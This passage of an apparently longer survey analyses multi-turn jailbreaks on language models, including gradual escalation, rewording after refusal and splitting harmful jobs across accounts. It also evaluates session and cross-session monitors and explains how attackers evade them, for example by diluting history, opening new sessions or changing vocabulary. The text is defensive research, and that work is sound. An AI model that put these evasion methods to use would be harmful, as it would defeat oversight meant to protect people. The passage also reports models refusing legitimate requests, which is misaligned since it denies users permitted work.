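A larger comparison from Cisco, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025), tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time in single messages and 64.21% in conversations. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the smallest increase, from 15.33% to 25.86%. Mistral Large 2 had the highest rate in conversations, 92.78%, up from 21.97% in single messages. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios in their table run from about 1.7 to 8.5.

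The two averages aren't directly comparable because the single messages were a sample of 1,024 from a private database, while the conversations were based on a separate list of 96 harmful goals. An old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked. Cisco also sells products that protect against such attacks.

A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Cisco's conversations typically lasted five to ten turns. If every turn had an independent 13.11% chance of success, five turns would succeed about 50% of the time and ten turns about 75%. The measured rate, 64.21%, lies between the two. Real turns are not independent, and many early ones don't ask for anything harmful. Even so, Cisco's averages alone can't show how much of the higher success rate comes from building on earlier turns and how much from trying more often.

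*MultiBreak* (2026) removes one of these problems by using the same harmful goals for single messages and conversations, and the conversations still exposed more weaknesses. To address the number of chances, Li and colleagues' survey compared asking once, repeating the request with minor rewording after each refusal, and escalating gradually from a safe, related topic. The repeated and escalating conversations were similar in length.

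| Model | Asked once | Repeated with minor rewording | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalation added at least 39 on every model. The small effect of repetition is consistent with the much larger gains from Best-of-N, because Best-of-N allowed up to 10,000 attempts.

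The size of the escalation effect may depend heavily on how the experiment defined success. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the same escalation method on GPT-4o. The method's success rate was 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three automated judges had to agree. The rate for a different escalation method fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Gradual escalation therefore does work, but the figures in the table could be far too high.

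The order of the questions can matter as well as their number, though not on every model. In a second experiment on seven older models, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the questions leading up to the final request. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew more sensitive, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for repeated mild questions. The increasing order did at least as well as both alternatives on every model, but tied with one of them on three.

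### When further refinement adds little

In a June 2026 study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the one in which fixed disguises had almost stopped working, attacks became, if anything, less likely to succeed with each refinement, which suggests that feedback does not always help. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a revised version of the study that adds Fable 5.1, reports how many attacks succeeded at each step. In the strongest attack, a second AI model wrote several candidate requests, dropped those that did worst and refined the rest, for up to three steps.

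About half of the successes came at the first step, before the attacker had any reply to learn from: 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. By the third step, few new attacks were succeeding. The step counts don't match the study's totals of confirmed jailbreaks (393 and 685), so they are better evidence of the pattern than of exact rates.

The Fable 5 counts, out of 7,826 goals, imply a success rate of about 3.2% at the first step and an average of about 1.5% of the remaining goals at each of the next two. Refinement may still have helped despite this decline, because attacks tend to succeed on the easy goals first, as they do with independent attempts. The search stopped after three steps, so we can't tell from it what a hundredth refinement would achieve.

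The search failed on more than 91% of the goals for each of the three models. Franco nevertheless concludes that such models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is fair if it means that an attacker who pursues thousands of different harmful goals will achieve some of them, but it is too strong for an attacker who wants one particular thing. If the first few refinements fail, the next one probably will too, and the attacker may need a different method or model.

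The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on the model. With Fable 5, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 0.42% of goals, compared with 5.02% for the full search. With Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.63% and 8.75%, so the search added little. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which makes the comparison between the two releases less certain.

Some of Fable 5's resistance came from not replying. It returned text for 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that got a reply, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply also gives the attacker less to learn from, which may have contributed to the search's lower overall success rate on Fable 5, but the study doesn't measure this.

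How much extra attempts help also depends on the attack method. *MT-JailBench* reduced the limit from as many as 50 exchanges to 10 and did not allow restarts. On GPT-5, the success rate of a method that repeatedly backtracks fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while that of a gradual-escalation method stayed at about 24%.

### Telling a changed judgment from a lucky sample

When a model refuses a request four times and answers the fifth time, the new wording or the conversation may have made an answer more likely, or the model may have answered by chance. Its judgment has changed only in the first case.

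An evaluator can distinguish these cases by sampling many new replies under three conditions. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| What the model receives | Replies that answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First version of the request, in a new session | 2 |
| Final version, in a new session | 10 |
| Final version, after the full conversation | 45 |

The rise from 2 to 10 comes from the rewording, which would reflect any lessons from earlier refusals, and the rise from 10 to 45 comes from the conversation. If all three figures were about 2, the original success would have been luck. The evaluator should leave that success out of the count, because it prompted the test and including it would bias the result upward.

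A real change in the model's response isn't always a failure. The model should respond differently if the user has dropped the harmful part of the request or explained a need that a safer answer can meet, so the evaluator also has to read what the model provided.

Records of real attacks rarely allow this test. Without rerunning the conversations in the Talos logs, for example, researchers can't tell whether repeating a bug-bounty claim made the model more likely to comply or only gave the user another try at the same odds.

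## Detecting escalation within one session

When a model refuses a request four times and answers it the fifth time, the four refusals remain in the session's history. Session-level monitoring uses that history to judge the whole session instead of its latest message. A monitor can give a classifier the entire conversation each time, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long, innocent-looking conversation can make a harmful reply look milder. Many monitors therefore keep a separate record of how suspicious each turn was.

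### From a turn's score to an action

After each message, a typical monitor scores the new turn and uses the score to update a running state, one or more numbers that summarize the session so far. The monitor acts if the state passes a threshold.

*THRD* (2026), a defense that needs no extra training, has a language model rate each turn from 1 to 5 and uses the rating to update the running state, so a single turn's score doesn't have to decide the outcome. One version of the rating instructions includes the rule that sensitive words alone do not indicate risk. This matters in security work, where honest users routinely mention exploits and malware.

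The obvious way to combine the scores is to average them, and Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why that fails. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one turn and still 0.5 after twenty, so with a threshold of 0.7 the user can persist forever. Corll's formula starts from the highest score so far and adds to it:

Session score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with any match) + 0.15 × (number of different categories matched − 1)

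Four turns that each score 0.5 in a single category now total 0.95, and the monitor blocks the request. A four-turn conversation with one turn scoring 0.3 totals 0.41 and passes. The categories include claims that someone in authority has approved the request. The formula also adds 0.2 when scores keep rising and 0.7 when the user sends several nearly identical messages in a row. The 0.7 bonus alone reaches the threshold, so someone repeatedly adjusting a long, harmless prompt could be blocked.

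On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of benign sessions. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences in an existing collection, which probably made them easier to catch than real ones. Raising the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.400 increased the share caught by 12 percentage points, because a group of these attacks had the same score and crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would be less uniform. The formula scores turns by matching known phrases, and it caught no attacks in two other collections where the attackers used innocuous language throughout.

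A trained network can maintain the running state instead. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one turn to the next and adjusts it after each message. On 210 jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, it had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two well-known open classifiers. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers work for Highflame, which sells AI security products.

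Passing the threshold doesn't have to end the session. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, suggest a warning, extra steps for the user, an entry in an audit log, or a stricter policy for the rest of the session.

### Signals that appear only across turns

A session's history contains several kinds of evidence that no single message does. All of them also have innocent explanations.

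| Signal | What the monitor compares | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording after a refusal | The new request with the refused one | The model refused by mistake |
| A changing identity story | What the user says about themselves now and earlier | A freelancer has several clients and roles |
| Rising specificity | The detail requested now and earlier | Learning and troubleshooting both work this way |
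| Purpose and action don't match | The stated job with the effect of the requested step | The user explained the job badly or started another one |

The recorded attacks contain two clear mismatches of the last kind: the denial-of-service tool supposedly meant for a home network, and the supposed bug-bounty hunter who wanted no record of the work.

Rewording is the easiest of these signals to measure and perhaps the most unfair. In Campbell and colleagues' study, models refused up to a fifth of the student defenders' legitimate requests, and a student who rephrased a refused request would have produced the same signal as an attacker. A monitor that counts refusals also counts the mistaken ones, so a model that refuses too much will make honest users look persistent.

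Mishra and colleagues measure three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from the purpose the user first gave, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often than before. A simple weighted sum of the three had an AUROC of about 0.60, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign session. A small network using the same kinds of signals reached 0.919 on attacks written by people, although it was trained only on synthetic ones. The signals seem to contain useful information that a sum with fixed weights mostly loses.

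They also found that in an existing test collection, every attack had three user turns and every benign conversation had one, so a program that only counted turns would have scored perfectly.

### A test that adds up the evidence

A sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is a principled way to decide how much each turn should count. The figures that follow are illustrative assumptions.

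Suppose a turn scorer flags 1% of the requests that ordinary users make and 20% of those that attackers make. A flag is then 20 times as likely to come from an attacker. A clean request is slightly less likely to come from one, by a factor of 0.80/0.99. Taking logarithms lets the monitor add the evidence instead of multiplying it:

Flagged request: ln(0.20 / 0.01) = +3.00

Clean request: ln(0.80 / 0.99) = −0.21

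The monitor adds these up and raises an alarm when the total reaches 9.16, which means the session's pattern of flags is about 9,500 times as likely for an attacker as for an ordinary user. The threshold comes from a target of catching 95% of attackers while raising a false alarm on 1 ordinary user in 10,000, since ln(0.95 / 0.0001) = 9.16. Three flags in a row total just under 9, so an alarm requires at least four flags.

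An attacker's total rises by an average of 0.20 × 3.00 − 0.80 × 0.21, or about 0.43 per request, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 9.16 after about 21 requests. An ordinary user's total falls by about 0.18 per request, so it rarely gets near the threshold.

If each request has a 2% chance of success, an attacker whom the monitor stops after 21 requests has had about a 35% chance of succeeding. Without the monitor, the chance after 100 requests would be 87%. The monitor limits N, the number of attempts, but doesn't change p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. It also can't undo an answer that the model gave on the third request, and the attacker can reset the total to zero by opening a new session.

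Halving the threshold to 4.58 would stop attackers sooner. The alarm would come after about 11 requests, and the attacker's chance would fall to about 20%. But an ordinary user's chance of ever reaching the threshold could then be as high as 1 in 97, compared with 1 in 9,500 before.

A patient attacker could exploit the plain running total. After 100 harmless requests it would stand at about −21, and the attacker could collect ten flags in a row without an alarm. Engineers usually fix this by never letting the total fall below zero, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Four flags in a row then always raise an alarm, but an ordinary user who keeps sending requests will eventually reach the threshold by chance, although this takes at least 9,500 requests on average.

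The calculation also assumes that flags are independent, but they tend to cluster because someone who spends an afternoon on one security problem will ask many similar questions. If the scorer wrongly flags the first, it will probably wrongly flag the next three, so four flags are weaker evidence than the test assumes.

#### How CUSUM does on real conversations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that applies CUSUM to the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. A trained network computes a risk score from the activations at each turn. The monitor converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. If the total is high but still under the threshold, the monitor simulates several benign and hostile continuations of the conversation, and raises an early alarm if the hostile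 ones would push the total much higher than the benign ones.

On three test collections, the monitor raised its alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful reply. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised theirs slightly after that reply on average. The monitor flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. Yan and colleagues had matched these conversations to the attacks by topic, which made them harder to tell apart from attacks than ordinary traffic, but a public chatbot could not act on that many false alarms.

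CUSUM works only if an attacker's turns score higher on average than an ordinary user's. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran their own version on 6,000 conversations in which the attack was spread over four polite turns. It raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the other conversations. The others seem to have been failed attacks, so the 15% isn't a normal false positive rate. The monitor missed the rest of the successful jailbreaks because their individual turns scored too low to add up to an alarm.

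### When the user really is a security engineer

The test compares attackers with ordinary users, but a real security engineer fits neither group. The scorer might flag 10% of an engineer's requests, for example, because so much of the work resembles an attack.

| User | Requests flagged | Average change per request | Average requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | −0.18 | At least 9,500 |
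| Security engineer | 10% | +0.11 | About 85 |
| Attacker | 20% | +0.43 | About 21 |

The engineer also triggers the alarm after about 85 requests, and a day's work with a coding agent could be enough to get there. With these weights, the total tends to rise for anyone with more than about 6.6% of their requests flagged. The figures 85 and 21 are approximations that ignore the floor at zero. Including the floor would trigger the engineer's alarm somewhat earlier.

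The operator could redesign the test to tell engineers from attackers. An attacker's request is only twice as likely to be flagged as an engineer's, so a flag would add 0.69 instead of 3.00, and a clean request would subtract 0.12. With the same threshold, catching an attacker would take about 206 requests on average. At a 2% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded by then.

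No threshold solves this, because the flags contain too little information to separate the two groups quickly. The operator needs a scorer that distinguishes them better or evidence from outside the conversation, such as verified access for professionals.

### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare among all the sessions a large service handles, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 95% of those and flags only 0.1% of the rest. In a million sessions, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones:

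Share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of sessions.

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every malicious session instead of 95% would leave the share of correct alarms at about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to almost half. This problem is hard to see in published test sets because they contain so many attacks. In Corll's evaluation, where about 1 conversation in 18 was an attack, 81.5% of alarms were correct. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would make fewer than 1% of alarms correct.

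Users who are flagged as often as the engineer make this worse. If 1 session in 100 comes from such a user and lasts long enough to trigger the alarm, a million sessions produce 10,000 alarms about these users and at most 100 about attackers.

A second check can help, as it does in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. If a slower review confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so 63% would be correct. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who reads the same conversation and is also suspicious of penetration testing would confirm many of the false alarms. It also makes sense to match the response to the evidence, since an alarm that is correct 9% of the time may justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

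### A detector that compares whole turns

In June 2026, Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler reported one of the larger tests of a session monitor in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They wanted a detector that could relate distant turns without the computation needed to process the whole conversation as one text. Language models usually compare every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each requires about 38 million comparisons in every layer of the network.

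Their detector first uses a small language model with 278 million parameters to summarize each turn separately as a list of numbers. A second network then compares these summaries to find patterns across turns, such as a return to a topic refused several turns earlier. It can also look back at individual words in any turn. The detector outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak and flags any conversation that scores above 50%.

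The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. These jailbreaks included 4,657 in which the user kept rephrasing a refused request, and 24,392 that made a harmful request seem respectable with a justification such as a claimed profession or academic purpose. The test set had 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 safe conversations.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Safe conversations flagged |
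|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Same first level, with turns simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both systems used the same first level. Averaging treats every turn alike, so many harmless turns can hide a few suspicious ones. Comparing summaries without looking back at the words caught 90.8% of jailbreaks but flagged 5.1% of safe conversations. Looking back at the words therefore seems to help mainly by clearing safe conversations whose overall shape resembles an attack.

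The comparison with the Claude models is less even because they are general-purpose models, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their detector for this task on similar data. About four in five of the safe test conversations come from the same four public collections as the safe training conversations, although the paper describes the test as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The researchers removed duplicates, but the detector had still learned what those collections look like, so it might flag more than 2.8% of another service's traffic.

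The overall false positive rate is a poor guide to how often the detector wrongly flags security professionals. Only 190 of the safe conversations were about penetration testing and similar work, and the paper gives no separate result for them. The detector made about 230 false alarms in total, so it could have flagged none of those 190 or nearly all of them.

The test also scored each conversation only once, with the final reply removed. A live monitor would run after every message, and each extra check could raise another false alarm. The paper defines a measure of how early the detector could warn but reports no results for it. If 1 session in 10,000 were malicious, these error rates would produce about 300 false alarms for each correct alarm.

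### What a conformal guarantee promises

Most detectors have a measured error rate but no guarantee for future attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides a guarantee using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The operator chooses what share of attacks to stop, say 90%, and the method finds a threshold that achieves it.

Conf-Guard updates a score after every turn, with lower scores meaning greater suspicion, and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of n malicious conversations, each labeled with the turn where the model first gives a harmful reply. The method then picks the most lenient threshold that would have ended at least (n + 1) × γ of these conversations in time, where γ is the target share. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold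 has to stop at least 55 of the 60. The extra 1 accounts for the new, unseen conversation.

The next malicious conversation has at least a 90% chance of ending before the user sees a harmful reply. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a bad one, and for small calibration sets.

The main assumption is that the new attack and the calibration attacks are exchangeable, meaning shuffling their order would not change how likely the whole collection is. This would be true if a company hired testers at random from a fixed pool and the next attacker came from the same pool. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. But the assumption fails if the attacker uses a method that nobody in the pool used, or has studied the filter and learned to stay above its threshold.

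The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the filter blocks honest users, so a filter that blocked every conversation would satisfy it. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If each one had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who started ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

#### How much a 5% budget buys

The researchers tested several scores. One was the probability given by an existing jailbreak classifier. Another measured how unusual a turn was by its average distance from the five most similar turns in a benign collection. Most of the scores depend only on the latest turn, so Conf-Guard mainly provides a well-chosen threshold and accumulates little across turns.

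The test data came from an AI attacker pursuing harmful goals with 13 known strategies and from the human-written attacks that Li, Han and colleagues collected in 2024. Some tests used a model that responded normally. Others used a model told to comply at the end, which isolates the filter's contribution. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with each filter's threshold set to end 5% of benign conversations.

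| Who wrote the attacks | Model's behavior | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| People | Told to comply | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Told to comply | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to comply | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard and the best classifier performed almost equally against AI-written attacks. The difference between 13.0% and 12.5% is one conversation out of 208. Conf-Guard did better against attacks written by people, but those tests had fewer than 90 attacks each, and a much larger share of them succeeded.

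The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of data, setting and classifier that Zhang and colleagues checked, apart from small dips they attributed to chance. With a compliant model, the settings that ended 5% of benign conversations guaranteed stopping 97% of the GPT-written attacks but only 44.5% of the human-written ones. An operator who wanted a 90% guarantee against human-written attacks would have had to end many more benign conversations.

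Even a 5% refusal budget is high compared with Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons topics, which refused 0.05% of traffic. When the researchers lowered the budget from 5% to 1%, the success rate of human-written attacks on the normal model rose from 19.8% to 44.2%. About 51% succeeded with no filter, so at 1% the filter made little difference.

They also tested the guarantee when the exchangeability assumption fails, by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on the other three. It held in most cases but not all. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says that if a monitor detects a change in the traffic pattern, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate.

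### A detector that failed on ordinary conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much a detector's apparent quality can depend on the harmless conversations in the test. The study examined GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the start of a compliant answer and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its gradient matches the typical unsafe one.

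The study applied this to groups of one or more consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group. With groups of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the method separated human-written jailbreaks from synthetic benign chats with an AUROC of 0.98. With real benign conversations from WildChat, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the threshold that had flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

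Real users discuss sensitive subjects, role-play, and write emotional or oddly formatted messages, while the synthetic chats were polite exchanges about topics such as cooking and travel. Most of the synthetic chats were also only two turns long, so some of the difference probably came from length. The WildChat sample contained a few jailbreak attempts that the study counted as benign, so the 91% makes the detector look slightly worse than it is. Neither problem comes close to explaining a tenfold increase.

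The detector did worse with more context, with an AUROC of 0.81 when it scored each message separately and 0.74 when it scored the whole history at once. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. This fits the Zscaler result, where averaging the turns lost much of what a more selective method could find. History still helps a detector that can pick out the relevant turns.

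The detector did worst on gradual escalation. On 149 successful attacks that an automated attacker built up step by step, scoring messages one at a time was no better than guessing. When the detector scored messages in groups of three, the AUROC was 0.31, so the attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't take as input.

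When the researchers repeated the human-written attacks on another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.59 and using the whole history worked best, the reverse of the result on Llama. These failures were found with one kind of detector on two small models, and a monitor that also reads the replies might avoid some of them. The threshold problem is more general, because any monitor needs a threshold and the right one depends on the traffic. The researchers advise operators to set it using their own users' conversations and set it again for each new model.

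## Linking sessions and accounts, and responding to a warning

A monitor that judges each session separately doesn't use evidence from earlier ones, but an attacker can carry notes from one session to the next. One espionage group that Anthropic investigated in 2026 saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so it could resume its campaign in each new session.

Cross-session monitoring links sessions or accounts and judges them together. The provider needs evidence that they belong to the same person, and every kind of evidence is sometimes wrong. Suppose a harmful task needs five parts that each look harmless. If one person collects them through five accounts that the provider fails to link, the provider sees five people with one part each. If five employees of a company each want one part for honest reasons, and the provider treats the company's internet address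 as one user, it sees one person with all five parts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors, splitting an attacker's history and merging the histories of strangers. A provider that accepts weaker evidence for a link will miss fewer attackers but merge more strangers.

### What can connect two sessions

| Link | Honest people it may merge | How an attacker may avoid it | What the provider must collect |
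|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everyone behind one business account | Open more accounts | A history for each account |
| Payment method | Families and companies that share a card | Use several cards | Billing details tied to conversations |
| Network address | Everyone in an office or school | Change connections | Records that can reveal location |
| Device | People who share a computer | Change or disguise the device | Identifying details of hardware and browser |
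| Similar requests | Students with the same assignment | Reword, or ask for unlike parts | The content of everyone's requests |
| Shared target | A company's staff, contractors and bounty hunters | Leave out the target's name | The organizations that users mention |
| Request rate | Businesses that run automated software | Slow down | The timing of every request |

Several links between accounts are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three rival AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. It cited matching network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*). Those accounts made over 16 million exchanges, which gave the company much more data to compare than it would get from someone who spreads 50 requests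 over five accounts.

Linking activity by account can identify the wrong person if the access was stolen. Anthropic found that one group of criminals ran attacks for about three weeks using a victim's stolen API key, a code that identifies a paying customer's software. A political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys and mixed that traffic with the owners' own. In the provider's records, such cases look like an established customer suddenly attacking other organizations. Fraudulent resellers cause a similar problem by passing many strangers' requests through the same stolen accounts.

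### An older idea from image classifiers

Researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem before chatbots were common. An attacker can fool an image classifier without seeing its internals by submitting many slightly altered copies of a picture and watching how the answers change. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing past queries and using a neural network to detect long runs of near-copies. They also introduced query blinding, a general method of attacking such detectors.

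The detector needed so much computing that it cleared its memory after each detection. According to *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a faster alternative, this left the detector vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Similarity was also an unreliable sign of an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that attackers learned to adjust their changes so that no two queries were similar enough to trigger an alarm.

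*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) describes a detector that adds a second stage to filter out similar but harmless sequences. In the paper's tests, it caught about as many attacks as Blacklight and raised no false alarms, while Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images. Making Blacklight less sensitive reduced its false alarms but also made it miss more attacks.

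Repeated attempts at one refused goal resemble these image attacks because the requests are similar to one another. But in task splitting, the parts of a job may have almost nothing in common, so a detector has to recognize what they accomplish together.

### Keeping a record for each user

The easiest case is an attacker who stays on one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assumed that a provider could trace all of a user's requests and asked how much of that history a monitor needs. An attacker can defeat a monitor that reads only the latest requests by sending enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out of view. The researchers therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together.

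With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier that the researchers had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Adding enough harmless requests to the history sharply increased false positives for every classifier tested.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the prompts look. Isak and Dressman first measured how much splitting a job helps an attacker. They counted an attack as a success if it achieved half the items on a checklist. Across nine models and two harmful projects, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Splitting made little difference on at least two of the models.

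The Magnet detector starts from a list of capabilities that experts consider necessary for each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which of these capabilities the replies supplied. Magnet adds to the user's inventory only the listed capabilities that the user didn't already have, and raises an alarm when the inventory contains enough of those needed for any one kind of attack.

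| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from looking across sessions. The test had 336 cases, and if half were attacks, Magnet's lead over the 20-message method amounts to about five attacks. But Magnet held up better when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught fell from 73% to 66% for Magnet and from 59% to 43% for the 20-message method.

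An inventory that only grows could eventually cause honest users to trigger an alarm. Over two years, a web developer might ask for a login page, code that sends email and a password-reset message, which are also parts of a phishing kit. Isak and Dressman didn't measure how often this would happen. They also assumed that the attacker uses a single user ID. To link accounts, they suggest using payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses, which are harder to change from one account to the next, but they tested none of them.

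### Searching for related requests across accounts

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concluded in February 2026 that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across batches of traffic as well as checking single interactions. This is hard to do fast enough to stop an attack, because comparing every request with every earlier one would take too long.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters to reduce the number of comparisons. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in the nearest cluster of earlier requests or starts a new one. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests from all accounts. If several moderately suspicious requests accumulate, or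 a new one scores high by itself, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor alone.

The researchers hid split cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the new system caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both with a false positive rate of 1.47%.

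These are real gains, but the system's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. Attacks are probably far rarer than 1 in 100 in real traffic, so most alarms would be false. The test also counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already obtained several useful answers.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor under 1,159 user IDs, and they could see all its scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could spread one campaign across neighboring clusters, so the researchers made the system check several related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the testers reused variations of the same attack under new IDs. It flagged more requests as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

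*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that works without any information about users. Its developers trained one network to give similar embeddings to different parts of the same harmful goal, even when the parts concern different subjects. A second, unmodified network helps keep the system from mistaking honest users with a common interest for a coordinated attack. In the developers' tests, TwinGate recognized more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

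A later test by a team with the same lead researcher was much less encouraging. Sun and colleagues ran the public version of TwinGate on programming tasks split into parts. At settings that blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts, it either stopped no attacks or blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The original tests used goals from safety benchmarks, so the system may have learned patterns that don't carry over to code.

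### When nothing reliable connects the accounts

Sun and colleagues also asked what the best possible monitor could achieve if an attacker's accounts can't be linked. Even with the full history of requests and perfect information about what each answer provides, it couldn't determine who would combine the answers. The provider's records would be identical whether the requests came from one attacker or several unrelated people.

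To stop a split job, the monitor has to block at least one part that the job needs. If honest users ask for the same part and nothing sets them apart, it has to block them too. When the attacker gets one try at each part, the best achievable result is:

Lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the number of legitimate requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful job. In a simplified case, the study had 91 jobs with 365 parts in total, and one legitimate request for each part. Stopping every job means blocking one part of each and the legitimate request that matches it, so D is 91, or about 25% of the legitimate requests. A monitor that may block only 1% of legitimate requests lets through about 96% of the jobs.

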